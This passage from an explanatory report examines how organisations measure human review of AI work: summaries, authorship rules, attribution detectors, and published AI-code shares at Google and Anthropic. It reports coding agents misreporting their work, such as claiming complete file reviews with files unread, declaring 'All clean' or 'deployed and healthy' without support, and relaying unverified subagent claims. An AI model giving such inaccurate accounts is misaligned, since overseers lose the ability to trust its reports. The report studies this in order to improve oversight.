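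*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, supports the same conclusion. Nine of the agents' final reports of complete work conflicted with the records, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. In one of the nine, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had produced the required results on two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers should spend their time on claims of success.

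### Does it include what would change the reader's mind?

Every sentence in a summary can be true even if the summary leaves out something important, such as a deleted queue. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked the agents to explain what their review had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread, even though reading one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read.

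In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 622 reports, or 55% of all runs, would have misled a reader about how much the agent had read.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Across all runs, the agent reported 1,718 of a possible 3,420, or 50%. Most of the misses happened before the agent began to write. It reported a defect 83% of the time when it had read every line needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when it had not. A reader can't tell which happened if the agent says it read everything. Reports that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs in which the agent had opened every file.

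Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their tasks demanding and refined them mainly on one family of Claude models, so the rates shouldn't be applied to routine work. But long, tedious reviews are also the ones people are most likely to hand over to an AI and least likely to repeat.

A summary can also drop the limits on a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific texts they summarised. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for human ones. If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, that odds ratio would imply that about 35% of the AI ones had. The models tested, which include ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed. Among those tested, newer models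 tended to do worse than earlier ones.

The limit that a summary leaves out may be the most important part for a reviewer. A careful officer would decide differently after reading "the fix works" than after reading "the fix works with a simulated mail server".

Omissions are also harder to notice than false additions. A reviewer who looks for a change that an agent falsely described will find that it is missing, but has no reason to look for a change that the description never mentions. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. In 45.4% the agent described changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it understated how much it had changed.

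### Could the reader go deeper?

The log is usually available, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom did more than skim it. One developer checked an agent's closing summary by comparing the changes it listed with the reasons the agent had given while working. The agent wrote both, so the developer was comparing two parts of the same account. Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of a large pull request, which is useful but is also an AI-written summary.

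Readers also need some sign that they should look beyond the summary. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean," which gave a user who read only that report no reason to ask for more. The line showed only that the check had finished, not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

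A link to the checker's output would have helped, but a link can also lead to real evidence that doesn't support the claim. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a status check for an older version of the software. A reader who followed a link to that check would have become more confident without being better informed, unless they also compared the version numbers. Yang and colleagues propose that reports name the version, the conditions of each test, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. They haven't yet tested whether this improves readers' decisions.

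A second AI system can do some of the checking. The detector that Yang and colleagues built compares each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims in the report, it caught 60%. A company that says "a separate system checked the summary" could mean a detector like theirs or a model that was simply asked to look for errors. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels and their detector may share some errors, in which case the detector would score lower against other people's labels.

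The third premise is therefore true only in a weak sense: readers could go deeper, but often they don't.

### How much each layer loses

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a summary shows a sign of a defect 60% of the time, and readers notice 80% of the signs they see. They catch:

0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of defects

Now suppose a second system condenses the summary and again keeps 60% of the signs. Readers of the shorter version catch:

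0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 29% of defects

With a third layer, readers would notice 17% of the original signs. In general, if each layer keeps a share p of the signs and readers notice a share q of those that remain, they notice p^k × q of the original signs after k layers.

This formula assumes that the losses are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose each system would keep 60 out of 100 signs if it saw all of them. If both would keep the same 60, the second layer loses nothing and readers still catch 48%. If their choices overlap as little as possible, only 20 signs survive both, and readers catch 16%. Two copies of one model probably keep similar signs, so a second layer may lose fewer signs than the formula predicts. But a second summary of the original log by the same model would probably add little, because it would tend to omit the same signs.

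The reader's 80% may also vary. Signs that remain after two summaries are likely to be the obvious ones, which readers notice more often, but a confidently worded summary may make readers less watchful.

Smyth and colleagues tested part of this with real agents. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they either required the main agent to delegate to other agents or forbade it. Requiring delegation raised the share of runs in which the agents opened every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report omitted this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

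The arithmetic also supplies the best argument for reading summaries: a reviewer can catch more defects in the same time, even though each summary is a worse source than the full record. Suppose 100 tasks have one defect each, a full record takes an hour to read, and a summary takes six minutes. In ten hours, she could read ten full records and catch eight defects, assuming the records show every sign of a defect, or read all 100 summaries and catch 48.

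### What courts have asked of people who read digests

Officials and company directors were relying on other people's digests long before AI, and courts have had to decide when that was enough.

*Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned maximum charges that the US Secretary of Agriculture had set for businesses selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The businesses alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on consultations with his staff. The Supreme Court held that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but that the official who made the decision had to consider and appraise it himself. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how far he had studied the record. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but there was little means of checking whether they had.

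In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia found that a minister, Robert Tickner, had failed a similar test. He had imposed a 25-year ban on work on a bridge to Hindmarsh Island to protect an area of significance to Aboriginal people. The law required him to consider an expert's report and the roughly 400 public representations attached to it. They reached his office in Canberra the day before he signed, while he was in or near Sydney. An adviser read the representations and told him that the report adequately reflected them.

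The court dismissed the Minister's appeal. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a representation takes "an active intellectual process directed at that representation", and that another person's assurance about a different document was not enough. Staff could sort the representations, group identical ones and summarise some technical papers. But some members of the public had made their points with photographs, which the Minister had to see.

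The High Court of Australia reached the opposite conclusion in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen had asked the Minister to restore his cancelled visa, and the file ran to 213 pages. The Minister read a 13-page summary by his department and a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing. He decided 30 hours and 20 minutes after the papers arrived, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*.

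In *McQueen*, the High Court held that the Minister could rely on a summary alone, provided it was accurate and gave a full account of the essential content. The law in *Tickner* expressly required the Minister to consider the attached representations, but the law in *McQueen* did not. A lower court was concerned that the Minister never saw McQueen's handwriting or the repeated pleas from him and his partner, but the High Court treated these as matters of detail.

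Two parts of the judgment are relevant to AI summaries. First, if a department's summary omits an important fact that a minister has to consider, he has failed to consider it, even though he relied on the department. Second, the Minister signed reasons stating that he had considered McQueen's documents. The High Court said that this statement should not be accepted as accurate, but it upheld the decision because reading the summary was legally enough. A coverage figure is also a claim about what someone looked at, so it is more like the Minister's statement than the validity of his decision.

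Company directors have less room to rely on summaries when the document is important enough. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a Federal Court of Australia case, the directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that wrongly classified about $1.5 billion of short-term debts as long-term and did not disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion, according to the law firm CGW. The directors argued that the facts had got lost in a very large set of board papers. Halseys' *Directors' duties* explains that the court accepted that they could rely on others, but not as a substitute for doing their own part.

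The court added that a board can control how much information it receives. According to Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, volume and complexity might excuse a failure to read less significant documents, but not the financial statements. Financial statements summarize thousands of transactions, and the directors had to read and understand that summary, but not every ledger entry behind it.

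These cases support AI summaries only up to a point. Nobody in *McQueen* argued that the department's summary contained an error, so the court could take its accuracy for granted. A reader who does the same with an agent's report will be wrong too often if the rate is anywhere near the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. The department was also summarising someone else's papers, whereas an agent often summarises its own work, so its report has the weakness of any self-assessment. A minister can also question the official who wrote a summary and expect that official to answer for it later.

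### Guidance on AI summaries

Professional guidance generally lets people use AI summaries if they check them. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association says that a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts need not read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in 2025, describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and tells judges to take care that the summaries are accurate.

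In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, an AI tool built by the UK government, to sort more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation into themes. Because this was the tool's first live use, officials also read every response. Reading them all is the most thorough check available, but it saves no reading, so it makes sense mainly as a trial.

The reasoning in *Healey* would presumably apply to company directors whether a manager or an AI wrote the summary. An AI summary of the board papers might be enough for a minor lease, but the directors would still have to read the accounts themselves.

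### Three ways to count it

If reading a summary counted as reviewing the work, the review rate would reach 100% once someone had opened a summary of every task. Supporters of counting it can point out that nobody reads everything, that courts accept digests, and that a reviewer with limited time may catch more defects by reading summaries. These are good reasons to read summaries, but they don't show that the reader has seen the work.

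The opposite position is that reading a summary never counts as review. This keeps the figure from overstating how much was reviewed, and it suits documents such as financial statements, which the reader has a duty to read directly. But it leaves out work that catches defects. A company whose staff read every summary carefully would report the same coverage as one whose staff read nothing, and managers might stop paying for the reading.

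Reading a summary is best counted as review of the summary. The company should report these reviews on a separate line, together with the results of checking a random sample of summaries against the underlying work. Suppose the housing association's agents finish 200 tasks in a month. Before the results take effect, staff read the full record of 20 tasks and only an AI summary of another 160. They then read the full records of 30 of those 160, chosen at random. In three of the 30, the summary had left out or misstated something that would have changed their decision.

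| What the association reports | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person read the full record | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| A person read only an AI summary | 130 of 200 | 65% |
| Nobody read either | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Sampled summaries with a serious fault | 3 of 30 | 10% |

The association would report 90% under the most permissive position and 25% under the strictest. The table contains both figures and also gives readers some idea of how far to trust the summaries. The estimated fault rate is imprecise, because with three faults in 30 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If it is near 10%, about 13 of the 130 tasks that staff know only from a summary have a summary with a serious fault.

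The sample does little to catch defects directly, since it adds only 30 full readings. It mainly helps the association decide when to stop relying on summaries for a type of work. It should include summaries that report complete success, because those give readers the least reason to look further.

The association should also state whether the summaries came from the agent that did the work, another system, or another system that linked to the record. A task with a linked record should move to the first line only if someone followed the link and read the full record. A manager who reads one page about all 200 tasks has read one document, which should not move any of them out of the line for tasks that nobody read.

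## Which work counts as AI work when people and AI share it

When a clerk at the housing association rewrites half of an AI-drafted letter, the association has to decide whether the letter still counts as AI work. It needs a membership rule, a test that decides which units are in the population. Without one, two honest clerks could count the same month's letters and get different denominators.

There are four main rules:

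- **Any AI involvement.** A unit counts if AI contributed anything to it.
- **Majority of the text.** A unit counts if AI produced more than half of it.
- **Fractional share.** Each unit counts in proportion to the AI's share, so a letter that is 30% AI-written adds 0.3 to the denominator.
- **Last substantive choice.** A unit counts if AI, and not a person, made the last decision that affected its meaning.

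### Five hard cases

| Case | Any AI involvement | Majority of the text | Fractional share | Last substantive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person rewrites an AI draft | Counts | Counts if most of the AI's words survive | The share that survives | Doesn't count |
| AI polishes a person's draft | Counts | Depends on how light changes are measured | Usually small | Counts only if the polishing changed the meaning |
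| A programmer accepts autocomplete suggestions | Counts | Counts if they make up most of the code | The accepted share | Doesn't count, if accepting is a choice |
| An agent carries out a person's idea | Counts | Counts | 100% | Counts, because the agent chose how to do it |
| A person edits an AI draft until no original sentence remains | Counts | Doesn't count | Close to 0% | Doesn't count |

The first rule is the easiest to apply, but it would count a 40-page report as AI work even if AI corrected only one comma. In an office where every word processor has AI built in, it could soon count every document.

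The majority and fractional rules need a measure of the AI's share. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses an "edit ratio", which is the number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If AI replaces 60 words in a 100-word letter, the ratio is 0.6. A majority rule based on this ratio would count the letter as AI work, even if its points and their order hadn't changed.

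A single number also hides how the AI's changes are spread. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split the amount of AI editing into two parts:

amount of AI editing = share of words affected × average size of the change to those words

Suppose AI lightly edits 80% of the words in one letter, and those words have an average change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another letter, it adds a new passage that makes up 20% of the words, and new words score 1. Averaged over all their words, both letters score 0.2. If the majority rule counts affected words, only the first letter qualifies as AI work, although the second is more likely to contain a promise the association never meant to make.

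How the last-choice rule applies to autocomplete depends on how closely the person considers a suggestion before accepting it. A programmer who reads one suggested line and accepts it has made much more of a choice than one who accepts 40 lines because they look plausible, but a log would record the same keystroke for both.

In the last case, the AI wrote almost none of the final wording, but it may still have chosen the facts and the order of the argument. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often texts used links such as cause, contrast and elaboration. On average, AI texts edited to seem human had a similarity of 0.95 to the AI originals, compared with 0.84 for human-written texts. Those edits didn't necessarily replace every sentence, so the result only suggests that structure can survive a complete rewrite. A factual error can certainly survive one.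 If an AI draft says a tenant owes £400 when she owes nothing, a clerk can reword every sentence and keep the error.

### One hundred documents

Suppose an office produces 100 documents of equal length in a month. AI wrote 20 entirely, people wrote 20 without AI, and the other 60 are mixed. AI wrote 70% of the text in 15 of the mixed documents and 30% in the other 45, and AI made the last substantive choice in 10 of the 60. People review all 60 mixed documents and 5 of the 20 that AI wrote alone.

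| Rule | AI work in the population | Reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI involvement | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| Fractional share | 44 | 29 | 66% |
| Majority of the text | 35 | 20 | 57% |
| Last substantive choice | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Wholly AI-written only | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The same people reviewed the same documents in every row. The broadest rule gives 81% and the narrowest 25%.

The broad figure is a poor measure of how much people reviewed the documents that AI wrote alone. It would still be 75% if they had reviewed none of those 20. The narrow figure leaves out 60 documents that also contain AI work and may contain AI errors.

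The last-choice rule has a stranger defect, which is that it drops documents from the population when people read and correct them but keeps those that nobody reads. Suppose the reviewers find serious errors in three of the five wholly AI-written documents and correct them. A person has now made the last substantive choice in those three, so they leave both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage falls from 50% to 12 out of 27, or 44%.

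The broad rule is best for a coverage figure, with separate results for mixed and wholly AI-written documents. Here, people reviewed 60 of 60 mixed documents and 5 of 20 wholly AI-written ones. The office could exempt spelling and formatting corrections so that the population doesn't grow to include every document, as long as it states the exemption.

### How organisations record who wrote what

All of these rules depend on a record of what the AI did, and the available records have large gaps.

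**Editor logs** record changes as they happen. According to Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), git blame, the standard tool for tracing a line's history, can show that someone changed the line but not whether that was a person, an AI or both. Cursor's draft standard, also called *Agent Trace* (2026), would have coding tools label each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A label can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. One early implementation, PyPI's *agent-trace CLI*, collects this information from Cursor and Claude Code and stores it first on the programmer's computer.

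The draft's "mixed" label covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that AI edited, so the first two hard cases look the same. The draft also doesn't specify what should happen to the labels when programmers merge or rearrange changes, which they do routinely. It allows a digital fingerprint for each block of code so that tools can find the block if it moves, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint. The draft gives no error rate. Code that a programmer copied from a separate chatbot could easily be logged as human.

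**Labels on commits** are more widespread. Many agents label their commits (saved changes), either by using their own account or by adding a line to the commit message. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories. In the October 2025 data, searching for both kinds of label found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, which is still a minimum. Searching for its account alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of them.

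The researchers also checked samples by hand. Every match they checked on an agent's account was correct. For message labels, 75% of matches were correct in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data. Of 146 correct message labels, 7 were on commits that a person had written with an agent listed as co-author. A label therefore shows that AI was involved in a commit, which is enough to count it under the broad rule but not under the others.

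Labels can also disappear. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that users can replace Claude Code's label with any text and turn Cursor's off. The default setting for Copilot's label changed in three consecutive releases of one popular code editor. A company's count of AI commits could therefore rise or fall sharply after a software update, even if its engineers work as before. Some projects also combine all the commits in a pull request into one, which can erase the labels. That probably explains why OpenAI's Codex appears in 814,522 pull requests in the AIDev dataset, while Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its label.

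A missing label doesn't mean that a person did the work. At least 5% of the pull requests that AIDev lists as human disclose an agent's help, according to *AgenTag* (2026). Anthropic says its internal attribution records also have gaps, and that the lines they don't credit to Claude include automatically generated code.

**Statistical detectors** try to identify AI work from its content. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from 2.7 million commits, of which 5.9% were by agents. The detector with the highest precision found about half of the agents' commits, and only 33% of the commits it flagged were by agents. In 100,000 commits, 5,900 of them by agents, it would flag about 8,800, of which 2,900 would be by agents. A company that used the flagged commits as its denominator would count about 50% too many and still miss half of the AI work. Some of the apparent false alarms may be agents'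 commits that never had a label, so the detector's precision could be somewhat higher than measured.

A detector of AI-written commits would also be easy to fool. Much of the evidence came from commit messages, which were typically 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people in the same projects. Among commits of similar size, one detector's chance of ranking a Claude Code commit as more AI-like than a human one fell from 79% to 54%, where 50% is random guessing.

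*AgenTag* reports a much better result for pull requests, scoring 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But that test used equal numbers of human-written and agent-written pull requests. If a detector caught 85% of AI work and wrongly flagged 15% of human work, 85% of its flags would be right when AI did half of the work, but only 26% would be right when AI did 5.9% of it.

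Detectors for ordinary prose do better, and they are more accurate under the narrow rule than under the broad one. On the same kind of 0-to-1 measure, one version of Bao and colleagues' detector scored 0.98 at separating wholly AI-written texts from the rest, and 0.93 at separating texts with any AI involvement from purely human ones. Shan and colleagues found that an existing detector, EditLens, caught 91% of AI-edited texts when set to wrongly flag 5% of human ones.

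Li, Sheng and colleagues built a detector for the harder task of distinguishing polished human drafts from edited AI drafts. With false alarms held to 1%, it identified 84% of the polished human texts and 75% of the AI texts edited to seem human. It averaged 83% across all four types of text, but this fell to between 31% and 76% on kinds of writing missing from its training.

Editing by professional writers also lowered the AI scores of AI-generated texts in 97% of cases, as measured by the version of Bao and colleagues' detector trained only on human and AI-edited texts. The lower scores suit the fractional rule, because the AI's share of the words had fallen, but they are a problem for the broad rule, because enough editing could put a document below the detector's threshold and exclude it from the population.

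Self-report can capture help that leaves no trace in the text, such as an idea from a chatbot. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff about each high-stakes decision, including whether AI generated the options or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They warn that researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and some workers don't report using AI at all.

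Sometimes nobody can determine afterwards whether a contribution counts as AI work. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had supplied only autocomplete suggestions, and the commits had no agent label.

The most reliable approach is to record the AI's part when the work happens and keep "unknown" as a separate category. Suppose 10 of the 20 supposedly human documents in the example were never reviewed, and nobody knows whether AI helped with them. Under the broad rule, coverage is 81% if AI helped with none of the ten and 72% if it helped with all of them. The office should publish both figures.

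### When editing counts as review

In the example, people reviewed all 60 mixed documents. If "reviewed" means only that each document had a human co-author, mixed documents would have 100% coverage by definition, because the human work that makes a document mixed would also count as reviewing it.

Suppose someone other than the co-author read 12 of the 60 co-written documents, and the five reviewed AI-written documents also had an independent reader. If only independent reading counts, coverage under the broad rule falls from 81% to 21% (17 of 80). Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap for agent-written pull requests, where the reviewed share depended on whether the person who ran the agent counted as the reviewer.

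There are good reasons to count editing. A clerk who rewrites a letter has probably read it more closely than a manager who opens it and clicks "approve", and her changes are evidence that she read at least part of it. She may also be the only person who knows the tenant's case. If her work didn't count, the office would have a reason to replace careful editing with a quick second approval.

However, an edit shows only that the person paid attention to the passage they changed. Someone who rewrites the opening of a ten-page report may never have looked at page seven. Co-authors also tend to overlook their own mistakes, and may have accepted the AI's framing of the problem early on. If a person writes a draft and AI then polishes it, the person's writing can't count as a review of the AI's changes, because the AI made them afterward.

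A co-author's work should count as review only if they read the whole document after the AI's last change, while they could still stop it from going out. The office should report this review separately from independent review. If 43 of the 60 co-authors read their documents this way, including the 12 documents that someone else also read, the office could report that a person read the final version of 48 of its 80 AI-assisted documents (60%), and that an independent reader saw 17 (21%).

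### Why copyright and academic rules don't transfer

The US Copyright Office considered many of the same hard cases in its January 2025 report on whether copyright can protect AI-assisted work. It concluded that protection requires human authorship, and that using AI as a tool doesn't remove protection from what a person created. A person's draft therefore stays protected after AI polishes it, and someone who creatively rewrites an AI draft can hold copyright in their changes but not in the AI's remaining passages. The Office also found that, with the technology then available, prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result. Copyright therefore wouldn't usually protect work that an agent carried out entirely from a person's idea.

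Copyright rules don't settle which work counts as AI work, because they concern what a person created, while a coverage figure measures what AI contributed and whether anyone inspected it. An editor who chooses 30 of 200 AI-written safety tips and arranges them in a handbook may own the selection and arrangement without having checked whether any of the tips are safe. An engineer who tests every line of an agent's code and finds nothing to change has inspected all of it without authoring any. Cursor's draft standard separates the two issues by stating that it doesn't track ownership or copyright.

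Li, Sheng and colleagues note that academic policies often let authors use AI to polish their writing without disclosing it, but prohibit disguising AI text to get past a detector. That distinction makes sense for judging whether a student cheated, but undisclosed polishing still matters for a coverage figure, because AI can change the meaning of a sentence while improving its grammar, and the author may not have reread it.

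## Denominators behind the share of code written by AI

Few companies publish their review coverage, but several publish the share of their code that AI writes. The amount of AI-written code is the numerator of that share and the denominator of review coverage, so a company that misjudges the share will also misjudge how much code there is to review.

### Google's two figures for March 2025

Over four weeks in March 2025, AI wrote either 28.7% or 70.6% of the code characters at Google, depending on whether pasted text counts. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for the company's code-completion tool, which suggests how to continue the code a programmer is typing. The numerator in both is the number of characters in AI suggestions that programmers accepted. For the 28.7%, the denominator is all the characters they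 typed, pasted or accepted from AI. Leaving out the pasted characters gives 70.6%.

Together, the two figures give the size of each part. Let A be the accepted characters, T the typed ones and P the pasted ones, and suppose there are 100 in total:

A ÷ (A + T + P) = 0.287, so A = 28.7

A ÷ (A + T) = 0.706, so A + T = 28.7 ÷ 0.706 = 40.7

That makes T about 12 and P about 59, so typed text was about 12% of the characters counted, pasted text about 59%, and accepted AI suggestions 29%.

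Neither figure shows who wrote the pasted text. A programmer may have moved it from another file or copied it from a chatbot. AI's share of the 100 characters would be 29% if people had written all the pasted text and 88% if AI had written all of it. The true share is probably nearer the low end, because programmers often move existing code around and much of Google's code is older than its AI tools.

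Leaving out pasted text makes sense when measuring how much typing the tool saves, since moving code isn't the same as writing it. But a reviewer has to read pasted code too, because code that worked in one place can fail in another. Most of the pasted 59% would belong under "unknown" in a count of AI work to review.

Even the wider denominator excludes pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. If these pastes had added 50 characters for every 100 counted, AI's share would have been 19%. The definition also counts characters as they enter the editor, without subtracting any that the programmer later deletes, so neither figure measures AI's share of the code that ended up in Google's products.

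Tabachnyk and colleagues use the share mainly to judge and improve the tool. When they began reusing earlier suggestions to show new ones faster, the share rose by 41% in relative terms, because programmers saw more suggestions and accepted a higher proportion of them.

### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) put AI's share of code characters at 50%, excluding pasted text from the denominator. The comparable figure is the 70.6%, which uses the same definition. Comparing the 50% with the 28.7% would suggest that AI's share had nearly halved in nine months, when by the same definition it had risen by about 20 percentage points.

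Pichai's figures seem to follow the other definition. In October 2024 he gave a figure of a little over a quarter, only four months after his engineers published the 50% figure. Kanchwala gives around 30% for 2025, before the share reached 50% that autumn. The 30% is close to the 28.7% for March, so Pichai was probably using a denominator that included pasted text, at least at first.

It is unclear whether the 75% he gave on 22 April 2026 also includes pasted text, because his statement, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), has no unit and no rule for counting such text. AI's share has risen by less than 5 points since March 2025 if the 75% excludes pasted text, and by about 46 points if it includes it.

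The 2025 definition may also have stopped matching how Google's engineers work. Pichai called the company's way of working "truly agentic" in April 2026, and Semafor describes engineers as supervising autonomous teams of AI systems. An agent edits files itself, so there may be no suggestion for a programmer to accept. Google would have needed a new rule to count code written this way.

### Merged code and all useful code at Anthropic

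Anthropic's figures differ mainly in which code they include. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed the claim the same month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated from public remarks and conversations with Anthropic employees that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. He thought AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once.

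Anthropic has since published higher figures for merged code, but Greenblatt's estimates are still useful for seeing how much code a merged count can leave out. Suppose there are 100 merged lines, of which AI wrote 50, and AI also wrote every line that nobody merged. For AI's overall share to be 90%, there must be 400 unmerged lines:

(50 + 400) ÷ (100 + 400) = 90%

Four-fifths of the useful code would then be outside the merged count. If the overall share were 75%, 100 lines, or half of the total, would be unmerged. Unmerged code often has no pull request, so nothing prompts a colleague to look at it. But a script that runs once can delete files or produce a wrong result that a researcher relies on.

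Greenblatt would leave some AI-written code out of any such count, including code that models write during their own training. A company that trains coding models may generate vast amounts of this code that nobody intends to use, and counting it could push the AI share close to 100% regardless of what the engineers were doing.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that its May 2026 figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production that its records can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Headlines about the report left out this distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the lower figure, while The Decoder's headline used "over 90%".

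Anthropic calls the 80% conservative because its attribution records have gaps and the total includes automatically generated lines. Suppose Claude wrote 80 of 100 merged lines, people wrote 10 and a code generator produced 10. Excluding the generated lines would raise Claude's share from 80% to 89% (80 of 90).

Infobae reported in October 2026 that a securities filing by Anthropic credited Claude with over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A contribution could be a line, a commit or a pull request. Unless it means a merged line, a change of unit may explain part of the rise since May.

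### The 26% of research work that Claude leads

Writing code is only part of building an AI model. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that covers all of its research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of this work, collaborated with people on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously.

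The 90% covers all work at the level of collaboration or above, so it includes the 26%. Claude therefore collaborated without leading on at least 64% of the work and played a smaller role in less than 10%.

The levels come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, according to IT之家, AI can complete most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. This appears to be the level Anthropic calls "leads".

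The unit is a type of task. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how each type of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the contribution levels.

The result could change considerably depending on how Anthropic weights the categories. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and those could take up much more or much less than 26% of the staff's time. IT之家's account of the method does not include a weighting.

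The percentage also depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. A broad category such as "running experiments" might count as collaboration, but if someone split it into ten narrower tasks, Claude might lead six of them. Epoch AI's first attempt at a list has just over sixty tasks, which its staff rated on the same 0-to-5 scale by how far they thought current AI automates each one. A company that used that list could get a different percentage from Anthropic's for the same work.

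Sampling from written records can also miss decisions made in conversation. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a project, their decision may never appear in Slack. AI probably leads such decisions less often than it leads other work, so leaving them out would make Claude's share look larger.

Another weakness is that Claude rates its own role, so the second model may misread the records in the same way as the first. Anthropic could test this by asking the people who do the work to rate a random sample of categories without seeing Claude's ratings. IT之家 reports that the company regards the measures as prototypes, and that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification.

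The share Claude led rose to 26% from below 1% in February, according to IT之家, and 1% in March, according to Reuters. Rating errors alone would have to be very large to produce that rise. But a category counts toward the share only once it reaches the "leads" level, and then it counts in full. If many categories were just below that level in the spring, one better model could have moved them all across at once, and the share would have risen much faster than AI's contribution to the work.

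### Surveys and public code

Outside the AI companies, estimates of AI's share come mostly from surveys and from public code. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. EconoTimes reports that 979 of them answered a question about what share of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The average answer was 42%.

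The 42% is an average of people's estimates, so someone who wrote 100 lines counts as much as someone who wrote 900. "Significantly assisted" also covers code that a person wrote with AI's help, so the figure is not a share of code that AI wrote.

Sonar's population included only developers who had used AI at work in the previous year. If 20% of all developers did not use AI, and so had an AI share of zero, an average of 42% among users would become about 34% among all developers.

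Hanover Research surveyed 200 technology decision-makers in the United States for the software company New Relic, and 67% said that AI generated or significantly refactored (restructured) between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code output. The 67% is a share of respondents but could easily be misquoted as a share of code. The respondents worked at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering, so the results don't cover companies that hadn't yet adopted it.

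Studies of public code can count actual changes, but only those they can identify as AI work. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4% in February. That figure leaves out all other AI tools and any Claude Code work without a recognisable label. Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces of several tools in AI developers' repositories and found higher shares.

| Source | AI's share | Unit | Population | Date |
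|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and Tabachnyk | 50% | Character | Typed or accepted from AI at Google | Published June 2024 |
| Tabachnyk and colleagues | 70.6% | Character | Typed or accepted from AI at Google | March 2025 |
| Tabachnyk and colleagues | 28.7% | Character | The same, plus pastes under 1,000 characters | March 2025 |
| Pichai, in EconoTimes | 75% | Not stated | Google's new code | April 2026 |
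| Redwood Research | About 50% | Line | Code merged at Anthropic | October 2025 |
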